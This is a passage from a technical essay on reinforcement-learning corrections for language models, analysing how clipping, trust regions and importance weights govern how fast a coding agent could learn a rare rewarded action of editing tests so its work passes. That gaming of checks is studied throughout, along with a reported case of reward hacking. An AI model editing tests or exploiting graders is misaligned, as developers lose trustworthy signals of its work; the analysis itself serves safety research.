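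Transfer also depended on how closely the two problems were related. In a separate test, Setlur and colleagues put one problem and its solution in the prompt and trained the model to solve another. When the same strategy solved both, the model's success rate within four attempts reached 63% on the trained problem and 60% on the one in the prompt. Ordinary training, without the solved problem in the prompt, reached 18% on the trained problem and transferred little to the other. When the problems were unrelated, including the solved one did no better than ordinary training.

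*POPE* (2026) reports similar transfer from short prefixes of human-written or other reference solutions. Its method solved 10% more of a set of hard problems than standard training did. The paper suggests that transfer occurs because models often backtrack while reasoning, so a model that starts from a prefix still passes through many of the states it would visit without one.

Likewise, if the coding agent earns reward by continuing from altered tests, related steps could become more likely in ordinary sessions, even if the edit itself has a weight of zero. The agent may also edit more tests itself, because one edit in the context probably makes another much more likely than one in a million. If the agent writes its own continuations, as in these experiments, those further edits would be on-policy samples with full weight.

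These experiments don't show how much the effect could raise the probability of an action that starts at one in a million. The rare theorem began at nearly 2%, and the prefixes came from correct solutions, so they led to states worth learning from.

### Truncated weights

A common way to control noisy ratios is to put a ceiling on them. Truncated importance sampling replaces the ratio with

min(ρ̄, π(a|s)/μ(a|s))

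where ρ̄ is the ceiling. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, used this in V-trace, a method for training game-playing agents on data from slightly older copies of themselves. V-trace learns a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. Espeholt and colleagues show that with a ceiling, the estimates converge to the value of a different policy, whose probabilities are proportional to

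min(ρ̄·μ(a|s), π(a|s))

This altered target policy lies between the source policy and the current policy. It equals the current policy when there is no ceiling and approaches the source policy as the ceiling approaches zero. V-trace has a second ceiling that affects how fast the estimates converge but not what they converge to.

Suppose the agent can make only the test edit or an honest repair, and the ceiling is 1. If the source makes each half the time, the altered policy makes the edit with probability 0.000002, twice the agent's own rate. If the source makes the edit with probability 0.999, the altered policy makes it with probability of about 0.001. The ceiling doesn't change the edit's weight in either case. The edit becomes more likely because the ceiling reduces the weight of the honest repair, which the source makes less often than the agent does.

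Language-model training often has no value function, so the ceiling affects only the weights in the policy update. It doesn't change the weight of an improbable outside action, because that action's ratio is already far below any reasonable ceiling. Setlur and colleagues tested importance-weighted training on correct traces as a baseline, and they used clipped per-token ratios because the exact correction was too noisy. The traces came from the same base model, but some weights were as small as 0.001 because the researchers had kept only the model's rare successes.

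A floor on the ratio would matter much more. CISPO, introduced in *MiniMax-M1*, uses the clipped ratio as a fixed weight, so tokens outside the bounds still contribute to the update. *ASPO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives CISPO's general formula, which has a lower bound of 1 − ε_low as well as an upper one. A lower bound of 0.8 would raise the edit's weight from 0.000002 to 0.8. Setting ε_low to 1 or more removes the floor.

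Ceilings mostly affect nearly on-policy data, where slight mismatches between the sampling and training software make the ratios of rare tokens erratic. If the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and the training software gives it 0.00003, the ratio is 3, and a ceiling of 2 removes a third of the token's weight. The ceiling doesn't raise ratios that are too low, so the average weight of such tokens falls below its correct value.

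In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi and colleagues found that truncation, which puts a ceiling on the importance ratio, made training less stable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should have approached 100% accuracy. They tried two algorithms, each with and without truncation. All four versions eventually collapsed, but the truncated ones collapsed earlier and performed much worse.

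The proposed hypothesis is that truncation biases the update by reducing the weight of rare tokens the most. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from other effects of truncation. If the hypothesis is correct, a ceiling on the weights weakens learning about rare tokens in the model's own samples but doesn't affect an outside test edit.

### Flipping the ratio

Wang and colleagues argue that importance ratios give the wrong weights to tokens in successful responses. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so only the ratio makes some count more than others. If a token in a successful response had probability 0.9 under the snapshot policy and has since fallen to 0.1, its weight is 1/9, so it gets a weak update when it should get a strong one. Tokens whose probability has already risen get weights above 1, which raises that probability further. Wang and colleagues attribute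 models' repetitiveness and loss of exploration to this mismatch. They see no such problem for tokens with negative advantages, where the weight shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (ASPO) addresses this by inverting the ratio for tokens with positive advantages, so the token in the example gets a weight of 9 instead of 1/9. ASPO keeps PPO's rule for dropping tokens whose probabilities have moved too far in the favored direction. It also caps extreme weights but keeps the tokens that have them in the update.

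The correct importance weight is 1/9, because the token appears in the data nine times as often as the current policy would choose it in that state. Wang and colleagues doubt that such a precise weight is useful when the advantages are so crude. They tested this by setting every ratio to 1 while reusing each batch for many updates. Peak accuracy changed by only about 0.4 points, and training was smoother.

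On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ASPO averaged 59.3 on mathematics, compared with 53.5 for DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. On coding, ASPO averaged 31.0 and DAPO averaged 26.8.

These results are weak evidence about outside traces because the average ratio in a response was about 1.0004, so setting the ratios to 1 changed very little. ASPO as published divides by the snapshot policy's probability, so the test edit would start with a weight of 1 whether or not its ratio was flipped. If the source's probability were the denominator instead, flipping the ratio would give the edit a weight of 500,000 before the cap. The low weight that Wang and colleagues want to correct also keeps the edit rare.

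### Rejecting whole responses

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that no rule applied separately to each token can correct for the missing product. For example, removing the edit from the update would leave the second and third tokens of the three-token trace with full weight.

The error in the per-token objective is the difference between the change in expected reward it predicts and the actual change. At each position, the error depends on how much the two policies differ in their probabilities for the next token, multiplied by how much they differ in their probabilities for the preceding tokens. The second factor can grow with every earlier token. If it grows steadily, the sum of the errors over T positions is proportional to T², which is how the classical bound grows.

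Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds by summing KL divergences along the response before converting the total into a difference in probabilities. Their bound on how much the policies differ in the text they produce before position t then grows with √t instead of t. The table uses a response of 4,096 tokens, with D, the largest KL divergence at any token, set to 0.0001 nats and D_seq, the divergence over the whole response, set to 0.01 nats.

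| Bound | Formula | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T(T − 1)·D | 1,677 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | (4/3)·T^1.5·D | 35.0 |
| Mixed | 2T·√(D·D_seq) | 8.2 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no update can change the expected reward by more than 1, and an error bound of 8.2 guarantees very little. Both divergences would have to be about ten times smaller to bring the bound below 1. In the paper, Li and colleagues describe their bounds as the first useful guarantee of improvement for long responses, but in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, they claim only that their method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds."

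At every token, Trust Region Masking compares the current policy with the one that generated the data. If the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any token, the whole response contributes nothing to the update. In tests on Qwen3-8B-Base, training with PPO clipping collapsed, while a threshold of 0.05 nats kept it stable. A threshold of 0.1 failed on its own but worked when combined with a limit on the average divergence. These thresholds are at least 500 times the value of D in the table, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than for the guarantee.

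The three-token trace would fail this test by a wide margin. The divergence at the first token, the edit, is at least 6.2 nats. When the source's full distribution isn't available, Li and colleagues recommend using half the squared logarithm of the ratio, which treats very small and very large ratios alike. For the edit, this is about 86. With either measure, the agent learns nothing directly from the edit or the two tokens after it.

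This is a stricter limit than the importance ratio, which allows a small update each time the trace appears. If the agent could only choose between the edit and an honest repair, a threshold of 0.05 would exclude the trace until the agent itself made the edit about 35% of the time. Until then, the trace could not directly raise the edit's probability, however often it appeared, though the agent's own samples and training on related actions still could.

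The same rule would discard most other outside traces too, because one unusual line break or LaTeX symbol can exceed the threshold. Longer responses are also more likely to fail. If each token had a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 95% of 500-token responses would pass but only 66% of 4,096-token responses would. Li and colleagues propose a variant that reduces the bias against long responses. Their experiments used the model's own samples, where mismatches came mainly from differences between software packages.

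The protection also depends on recording the source's real probabilities. If the training software records the snapshot policy's probabilities instead, the measured divergence is zero at the first update, and the trace passes.

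## What clipping and trust regions allow in one round and over many

Most training runs rely on PPO's clipping, which drops individual tokens from the update rather than rejecting whole responses. Whether it drops the test edit depends on the edit's advantage, its ratio and the ratio's denominator.

### PPO's four cases

While a token's ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, PPO gives the token an ordinary update weighted by that ratio. Outside those bounds, the result depends on the sign of the advantage.

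| | Ratio above 1.2 | Ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | No update | Ordinary update with weight r |
| Negative advantage | Ordinary update with weight r | No update |

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) splits this rule into a proximity criterion (the ratio has left the interval) and a direction criterion (the update would push it further out). The direction criterion comes from the minimum in PPO's objective. Without the minimum, an action whose probability other updates have moved the wrong way can't recover. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) found that PPO without the minimum performed extremely badly.

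Suppose the denominator is the source's true probability, 0.5. The test edit then starts with a ratio of 0.000002. If the edit has a positive advantage, PPO doesn't clip it, and the agent gets the same tiny update as under exact correction. If the advantage is negative, PPO clips the edit from the start, so it contributes no gradient. This makes little difference, because the update would also have been weighted by 0.000002.

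If the source makes the edit half the time, the upper bound takes effect only when the agent's own probability of making it reaches 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6. If the source makes the edit 1% of the time, the limit is 0.012. If the source makes it more than 83% of the time, the bound never takes effect, because the agent's probability would have to exceed 1.

An outside source doesn't change between rounds, so this limit stays in place however long training continues. The limit lies slightly beyond the source's own behavior and applies only to the outside traces. Well before the agent edited tests 60% of the time, its own samples would contain many edits, and the ratios for those samples have a different denominator.

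Clipping can also push the agent toward the source's behavior. Suppose the agent can only edit the tests or repair the program honestly, and both earn an advantage of +1. The source repairs honestly half the time and the agent almost always does, so the honest repair has a ratio of about 2. Without clipping, the updates toward the two actions would cancel on average. PPO drops the update toward the honest repair and keeps the one toward the edit, so the edit's probability slowly rises. It stops at 0.4, where the honest repair's ratio has fallen to 1.2 and the updates cancel again. Reaching that point would take about half a million steps with a learning rate of 1, so the effect matters mainly if something else makes the edit more likely first.

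### How a small bound compounds

If engineers use the snapshot policy's probability as the denominator, the edit starts every round with a ratio of 1. Clipping stops the edit's own update once its probability has risen by 20%, from 0.000001 to 0.0000012. The next round begins with a new snapshot, and the edit can rise by another 20%. After k rounds, its probability can be as high as

p_k = 0.000001 × 1.2^k

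Many recent runs raise the upper clipping bound to 1.28. This change, called Clip-Higher, comes from *DAPO* (2025), which sets the lower and upper bounds separately.

| | Upper bound 1.2 | Upper bound 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 rounds | 0.000006 | 0.000012 |
| After 25 rounds | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| After 50 rounds | 0.009 | 0.23 |
| Round in which the edit passes 0.5 | 72 | 54 |

Clipping against a snapshot only delays the edit, even with a stricter bound. With an upper bound of 1.1, the edit's probability could pass 0.5 in round 138. A lower starting probability doesn't add much time. Starting from one in a billion, the edit would need 110 rounds under the original bound instead of 72, whereas exact correction would make the wait a thousand times as long.

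The table gives the fastest growth that clipping permits, and real growth may be slower. In the one-logit model with a learning rate of 0.01, the edit's ratio reaches 1.2 only after about 18 updates on the edit in one round, so a run with four or eight updates per round would never reach the bound through the edit's own samples. The edit's probability would then pass 0.5 after about 1,400 updates, the same as without clipping.

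Implementations often combine clipping with early stopping, which ends a round once the KL divergence from the snapshot grows too large, as *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes. Early stopping wouldn't slow the edit, because a 20% rise in its probability from one in a million adds about 0.00000002 nats to the divergence in that situation, far below any practical threshold.

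### When clipping does nothing

If each batch gets only one update, clipping never acts. The policy and its snapshot are identical when the software computes the gradient, so every ratio is 1, and the run discards the batch before any ratio can reach a bound. (Small numerical differences between sampling and training software are an exception if the ratio includes them.)

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* about GRPO and their alternative to it, which are the same algorithm under those conditions. They add that verl, a popular training library, can split a batch into several smaller updates, while TRL, another popular library, only reuses the whole batch. The same recipe can therefore clip tokens in one library and never clip any in the other, so a clipping bound in a run's configuration file doesn't show that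 the run clips any tokens.

### How ratios overshoot the bound

Clipping also can't keep a ratio below 1.2 once there are several updates, because it checks the ratio only before each step. A token with a ratio of 1.19 still gets a full update, which can carry the ratio well past the bound. In the one-logit model with a learning rate of 1, the first step of a round multiplies the edit's odds by 2.7.

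Later steps can push a clipped token's ratio further past the clipping bound, even though the token no longer contributes to the gradient. Updates on similar tokens can change its probability through shared parameters, and optimizers with momentum carry earlier gradients forward. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough step moves the ratio further past the bound whenever the whole batch's gradient points in the direction that the token's advantage favors. In a million samples from simulated control tasks, 25% to 45% met this condition, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task, despite a bound of 1.2.

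*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports similar figures for a simulated four-legged robot. With clipping bounds of 0.9 and 1.1, ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, and the range widened with more passes over each batch. These networks were much smaller than language models and their learning rates much higher, so the exact figures probably don't carry over, but ratios can overshoot the bounds in language models by the same mechanism. Even moderate overshoot shortens the delay considerably. If the edit's probability could quadruple each round, it would pass 0.5 in the tenth.

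A more basic problem is that PPO clips ratios only for actions in the batch. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, keeping one action's ratio within its bounds doesn't limit the KL divergence between the old and new policies, since the probabilities of the other actions can still change by any amount. If no trace in the batch contains the test edit, training on related actions could make it a hundred times as likely in one round, and that increase wouldn't cause PPO to clip any tokens.

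Çağatan and colleagues replace clipping with a penalty that pulls a ratio back after it leaves the interval. Their objective for each token is

r·A − |A|·(r − 1)² / (2ε)

which is highest at 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at 1 − ε for a negative one. They trained 80 Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, varying how often each batch was reused. GRPO became unstable at around eight uses per batch and collapsed by 16 in most configurations, while the penalized version stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy. The pull should hold the edit closer to its 20% allowance in each round. But the allowance still starts from a new snapshot each time, so it compounds as before.

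### The guarantee behind trust regions

PPO's bounds are a substitute for Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a 2015 method with a mathematical guarantee, and take less computation. TRPO limits how far the whole policy can move from the one that produced the data. One measure of that distance is total variation, the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. It is calculated as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all actions.

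In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi and colleagues adapt the guarantee to language models. For responses of at most T tokens,

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 2ξ·T(T − 1)·D²

Here J is a policy's expected reward, L is the improvement estimated from the old policy's samples, ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and D is the largest total variation at any token. Both sides are zero when the policy hasn't changed. Any new policy that makes the right side positive therefore raises the expected reward, and repeating the process can't lower it.

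The subtracted term is a version of the classical error bound described earlier, using total variation instead of KL divergence. With 4,096 tokens and rewards of at most 1, the term stays below 1 only if no token's distribution moves by more than about 0.00017. Even under this limit, the test edit's probability could rise from 0.000001 to about 0.00017 in one round, an increase of more than 170 times.

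Qi and colleagues derive a second bound, which subtracts four times the total variation summed over the response. That sum could stay small even if the probability of a single token changed a great deal. Both bounds concern expected reward, so if the grader rewards edited tests, a policy that edits more of them counts as an improvement.

TRPO's calculations require too much computation for large models, so PPO checks ratios instead. Qi and colleagues criticize this substitution. Total variation at a token equals half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy, but PPO uses |r − 1| for only the one action that was drawn, in effect estimating the average from a single sample.

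In one example, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, and PPO clips the change although little probability has moved. PPO allows another token to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.808, although this moves 0.19 of the probability.

The criticism is sound if the goal is to limit how much a model's writing changes overall. For restrained behavior, the ratio is more useful. A hundredfold increase in test edits would matter to the developer but would shift less than 0.0001 of the total probability.

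### Limits on moved probability

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's direction criterion and replaces the ratio in its proximity criterion with a divergence. DPPO drops a token if the divergence D exceeds a threshold δ and either of these holds:

- the advantage is positive and r is above 1
- the advantage is negative and r is below 1

Computing the divergence over a whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version combines all tokens other than the sampled one into a single category. Total variation then reduces to |π − μ|, the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. The experiments used thresholds of 0.15 or 0.2 for total variation and 0.05 nats for KL.

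*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting |π − μ| to δ is the same as limiting |r − 1| to δ/μ. The permitted ratio therefore grows without bound as μ, the starting probability, falls. For a token at 0.99, a threshold of 0.2 permits the ratio to change by about 20%, much like PPO. For the test edit with a snapshot denominator, the same threshold permits a ratio of about 200,000.

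The next table compares the rules for an edit that starts at 0.000001, assuming a new snapshot each round and no overshoot.

| Rule | Highest probability after one round | Round in which the edit can pass 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, upper bound 1.2 | 0.0000012 | 72 |
| Clip-Higher, upper bound 1.28 | 0.00000128 | 54 |
| DPPO, KL threshold 0.05 | 0.049 | 5 |
| DPPO, total variation threshold 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 |

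With typical learning rates, an edit's probability wouldn't rise from one in a million to 0.2 in one round, so the last two rows mean that DPPO would place no practical limit on the edit while it was rare. The learning rate and the number of updates would determine how fast its probability rose. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position, so the first token of a test edit has the same limit as a line break.

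A version of DPPO that tracks the 20 most likely tokens can be stricter. Suppose the probability of the honest repair has risen from 0.90 to 0.99 since the snapshot, and the probability of the edit from 0.000001 to 0.00001. The KL divergence is about 0.14, above the threshold of 0.05, so DPPO drops a rewarded edit even though the edit contributed almost nothing to the divergence.

Zhou and colleagues' revised rule would restore the edit's update. It drops a token only if the next step would increase the divergence, and here raising the edit's probability lowers that of the honest repair, which moves the policy back toward the snapshot. They report better stability and performance with this rule, but it removes the only limit that DPPO happened to impose on this edit.

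Yao and colleagues object that both PPO and DPPO stop updates at the boundary and never pull the policy back. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's update by a factor that shrinks to zero at the boundary and turns negative beyond it. DRPO uses the same boundary as DPPO, so it still barely limits updates to a rare edit.

Smooth penalties like DRPO's and Çağatan and colleagues' pull the agent toward whichever policy is in the denominator. For outside traces, that policy is the source if the denominator is the source's true probability. Suppose the edit has an advantage of −1. With ε = 0.2, the pull in Çağatan and colleagues' formula outweighs the negative advantage, and the net update raises the edit's probability with a weight of 4r, or 0.000008. DRPO's formula with a threshold of 0.2 gives a weight of 1.5r. These amounts are tiny, but they have the wrong sign, so the agent becomes slightly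 more likely to repeat an action that the grader punished. Both methods were designed for a model's own samples, where ratios start near 1 and the problem doesn't arise.

### What rare tokens contribute to training

DPPO's loose treatment of rare tokens is deliberate. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO and Clip-Higher, and found that the clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below 0.15. When they removed the clipping bounds for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, reward rose substantially faster.

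They also listed the tokens that a 4-billion-parameter model's training run clipped most often. Because the lists include words such as "Wait", "Next" and "Since", as well as digits and mathematical symbols, they conclude that clipping interferes with reasoning. But the lists also include "the" and the comma. A ranking by raw counts favors tokens that are common everywhere, so it is weak evidence that clipping disproportionately affects reasoning steps, and the finding about probabilities is better supported.

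Removing only the upper bound for tokens with probability below 0.1 kept the model's entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower bound sped up early learning, but entropy later collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both worked best. The upper bound is the one that limits learning from a rewarded test edit, and these results suggest that removing it helps mainly by preserving variety when the lower bound is also removed.

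These experiments treat a token with probability 0.05 the same as one with probability one in a million, although the benefit probably comes mostly from the former. In one of the same paper's runs, tokens outside the 20 most likely at each position held only 0.6% of the probability at the start and 0.1% after 100 steps. A developer could lift the bounds for tokens with probabilities between, say, 0.001 and 0.1 and keep PPO's upper bound for tokens below 0.001. This would preserve the 72-round delay for most of the edit's rise, perhaps without slowing learning much, but none of these papers tested such a rule.

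In larger experiments on models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and finished with better results. It also learned faster when the reward came from a learned model of human preferences instead of an answer checker, reaching a reward of 70.3 after 450 steps, compared with 45.2 for GRPO. The researchers used the checkpoint from step 150 for an outside evaluation, AlpacaEval, where DPPO beat GRPO by 80.9 to 77.1. They chose that checkpoint because later ones scored lower on AlpacaEval despite earning more reward, which they take as a sign of reward hacking. Faster learning can also lead a model to exploit flaws in the reward model sooner.

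### Clip-Higher and BandPO

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why raising PPO's upper bound slightly, as Clip-Higher does, can't give rare tokens much room to increase. With a fixed bound, a token's largest permitted increase is proportional to its old probability. When the upper bound is 1.2, a token at 0.08 can gain only 0.016. Letting it gain 0.4 would require an upper bound of about 6, which would put no limit on how much a token at 0.8 could increase.

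BandPO calculates upper and lower bounds on the ratio separately for each token. It finds the highest and lowest probabilities the token could have if the whole distribution stayed within a divergence δ of the snapshot, then converts these into ratios. For total variation, the upper bound is the same as DPPO's, 1 + δ/p, where p is the token's old probability. The experiments used a KL limit, usually 0.05. If KL is measured as in TRPO, the test edit's probability could again rise to about 0.049 in one round.

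On four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, BandPO's average score on three mathematics competitions was 2.4 to 4.4 points higher than GRPO's and 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than Clip-Higher's. In the 3-billion-parameter run, clipping at the upper bound of tokens with probabilities below 0.2 made up about 20% of all clipping under the fixed bounds. This share reached 60% in GRPO's first 50 steps. BandPO reduced it to almost zero, but still clipped about as many tokens as GRPO because its bounds are tighter for likely tokens. When Li and colleagues loosened those tighter bounds to match Clip-Higher's, average scores fell on all four models.

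BandPO therefore loosens the limits on rare tokens and tightens them on common ones, without relaxing control overall. This improves mathematics scores and removes most of the delay that PPO's clipping imposes on a rare action.

### Data from an old policy

Clipping affects stale data more because the policy has had time to move away from the one that generated the text. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, trained models on responses generated at least 256 updates earlier. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of these stale tokens, compared with 0.05% of fresh ones. Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 47.0% with stale data and 51.6% with fresh data. Without clipping, training on stale data did much better at first, sometimes as well as with fresh data, but then collapsed.

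The test edit's probability also compounds more slowly when the ratio's denominator comes from an old policy. In their setup, a round has four updates, so 72 rounds on fresh data take 288 updates. If the denominator comes from the policy of 256 updates ago, the edit's probability can grow by 20% only once every 256 updates, and it needs about 18,400 updates to pass 0.5. The same lag makes GRPO slow to learn useful tokens from stale data, and it would slow the test edit in the same way.

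Zheng and colleagues' method, M2PO, removes most of this lag. It squares the logarithm of each token's ratio and averages the results over the tokens whose updates would push the ratio further from 1. It then drops the tokens with the largest values, one at a time, until the average is no more than 0.04. In the 32-billion-parameter run, M2PO dropped only 0.06% of tokens and reached 52.6% accuracy when trained on stale data, slightly better than GRPO trained on fresh data.

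M2PO measures relative change, as PPO does, so a rare edit counts heavily. An edit that has become 1,000 times as likely has a squared log ratio of about 48. But M2PO limits the average across the batch. In a batch of 512,000 outward-moving tokens, the squared log ratios can total about 20,500, and 64 copies of that edit would use 15% of this allowance. M2PO would keep all 64 if the other tokens had changed little, but would drop them first if the rest of the batch exceeded the allowance.

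*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts PPO's bounds during training. In the paper's experiments, training became less stable and entropy fell faster as the data grew staler. Fixed bounds kept many low-probability rewarded tokens from contributing to the updates, while tokens from failed responses dominated them. BAPO raises the upper bound in small steps, and then the lower one, until rewarded tokens contribute a chosen share of the update. It outperformed both the baseline and Clip-Higher at several levels of staleness.

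In a preliminary test by Xi and colleagues, raising the upper bound improved performance and loosening the lower bound hurt it. Qi and colleagues found nearly the reverse early in training, when removing the lower bound gave the faster start. This may be because they changed the bounds only for tokens with probability below 0.1, whereas Xi and colleagues appear to have changed them for all tokens. Both groups found that loosening the lower bound alone eventually caused entropy to collapse.

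BAPO raises the upper clipping bound when failures dominate the batch, which is likely when the coding agent faces tasks it can't solve honestly. Those are also the tasks on which a test edit stands out most as a success. The developer sets a maximum for the bound, which would determine how fast the edit's probability could compound.

### Which limits keep training stable

Developers can't simply remove these limits. In the experiment Qi and colleagues used to study truncation, training without clipping or a mask collapsed even at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶, while DPPO stayed stable and solved nearly all the problems.

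They then looked for the smallest rule that would prevent the collapse and found that they only had to drop tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by 0.5 or more since sampling. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5% of updates were in the harmful group, in which training kept lowering the probability of tokens that had been likely under the model. They suggest that these updates damage the model's existing knowledge.

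This minimal rule places no limit on actions with positive advantages. In that experiment, at least, stability didn't depend on limiting how fast a rare rewarded action's probability could grow, either by ratio or by moved probability. A run could limit moved probability for penalized tokens to keep training stable, and separately limit the ratio for rare rewarded tokens to keep restrained behavior rare.

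The choice of denominator is harder to reconcile. Training collapsed when Qi and colleagues measured DPPO's divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of those recorded during sampling. They conclude that a trust region must be centered on the policy that produced the data. For an outside trace, that policy is the source. A trust region around the source doesn't block a rewarded edit until the agent edits tests more often than the source does. Centering the region on the snapshot slows learning of the edit in each round, but the center moves with the agent from one round to the next.

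## Training methods that give improbable outside tokens more weight

A correct solution from a stronger model often depends on steps that the student would almost never write, and the importance ratio shrinks the updates toward those steps too. Yan and colleagues included one DeepSeek-R1 trace in every eight responses and set the ratio's denominator to 1 for those traces. Their model averaged 44.4 on six mathematics benchmarks, slightly below the 45.5 it reached when trained without outside traces.

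Several groups have designed new weights to recover the learning lost on improbable tokens. Two of these weights would let the agent learn the test edit within dozens of demonstrations, while the others would give about the same result as the plain ratio.

### How LUFFY weights outside tokens

Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, uses only traces that reach the right answer in at most 8,192 tokens. This filter left about 45,000 of 94,000 problems. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A response's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

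The outside trace matters most on problems the model can't yet solve. If the model's own seven attempts all fail, the trace has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt has one of −0.125. If four succeed, the trace's advantage falls to 0.375, and if all seven succeed, it is zero.

LUFFY sets the importance ratio's denominator to 1, so it doesn't need the missing source probabilities or have to reconcile DeepSeek-R1's tokenization with the student's. The ratio then can't exceed 1, which makes PPO's clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 unsuitable, so LUFFY doesn't clip outside tokens. It also sets the KL weight β to 0.

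The last ingredient is a shaping function, which replaces the ratio π with

f(π) = π / (π + 0.1)

The derivative of f is 0.1/(π + 0.1)². Since ∇π equals π·∇ log π, the gradient of f(π) is ∇ log π multiplied by

0.1π / (π + 0.1)²

When a token's probability π is far below 0.1, the denominator is about 0.01, so the weight is about 10π. The test edit gets a weight of 0.00001 instead of 0.000001. The weight peaks at 0.25 when π is 0.1, and it is smaller than the plain ratio when π is above about 0.22. Shaping moves the emphasis from tokens the model would probably write anyway to tokens it gives a probability of a few percent or less.

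The weight still approaches zero as π does. In the one-logit model from earlier, the test edit would need about 100,000 demonstrations to reach a probability of one half, compared with a million under the plain ratio. The constant 0.1 determines the size of this boost. Yan and colleagues tried values from 0.05, which multiplies the weight of the rarest tokens by 20, to 0.5, which multiplies it by 2, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy.

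They also prove that training with importance weights converges to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes upper and lower bounds on the weights, and the guarantee loosens with the square root of the ratio of the upper bound to the lower. If the weights range from one in a million to 1, the bound on the squared gradient is 1,000 times looser than with equal weights. The theorem concerns convergence and places no limit on what the model learns.

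### LUFFY's results

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The second column of scores averages three tests of science and general reasoning, which were outside the training data.

| Training method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with an added fine-tuning loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
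| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY, 500 steps | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, 860 steps | 50.4 | 61.8 |

LUFFY's gain in mathematics is substantial. The paper also highlights a gain of 6.2 points on the other benchmarks, but that is relative to an earlier model from another group. The gain over the researchers' own on-policy run is 0.5 points. The longer LUFFY run did better, but the on-policy run wasn't trained for the extra steps.

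Shaping accounts for only part of the improvement in mathematics. It raised the average from 44.4 to 47.8, and removing PPO's clipping from the model's own samples as well added the other 2.3 points. When Yan and colleagues applied the shaping function to a run without outside traces, the average fell from 45.5 to 42.0.

The best evidence for outside data in "Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance" comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model. The easy training set contained problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved within 2,000 tokens, and the hard set contained problems that it solved within 4,000. On the hard set, the reward from on-policy training fell to zero, while LUFFY's rose steadily.

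LUFFY also made the Qwen model write much more like DeepSeek-R1. Yan and colleagues measured the overlap with DeepSeek-R1's text on 1,000 held-out problems using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. LUFFY scored 44.8, compared with 57.5 for fine-tuning and 8.8 for on-policy training. Most of DeepSeek-R1's style transferred even though LUFFY's weight vanishes for the rarest tokens, probably because few stylistic choices have probabilities anywhere near as low as one in a million.

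### Weight functions compared

Zhang and colleagues, who compared training on expert data with and without the importance ratio, propose CHORD. It adds a fine-tuning loss on expert solutions to ordinary GRPO and multiplies each expert token's loss by π(1 − π). For rare tokens, this weight is almost identical to the plain ratio with a denominator of 1. CHORD's innovation is to reduce the weight of tokens the model already favors, so that the model doesn't become overconfident.

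**RL-PLUS.** Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, divide by a mixture of policies:

2π / (π̂ + π_old)

Here π̂ is an estimate of the source's probability, the average of the snapshot policy and a uniform distribution over possible outputs. The method also multiplies the advantage by (1 − π)^γ, which gives improbable tokens more relative weight, and it doesn't use clipping.

At the start of a round, π equals π_old, so the ratio is 2π/(1.5π + 0.5u), where u is the uniform probability. The ratio is about 4/3 for any token whose probability is well above u, even a rare one, because the u term is negligible and π cancels. It falls below 1 only for tokens less probable than u.

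The estimate can be badly wrong for an outside trace, because Dong and colleagues derive it by assuming that the source is equally likely to be the snapshot or a uniform guesser, and a stronger model is neither. Suppose u is 1/150,000, one over the size of a typical vocabulary. For a source that makes the test edit half the time, the estimate would be about 0.000004, too low by a factor of 130,000.

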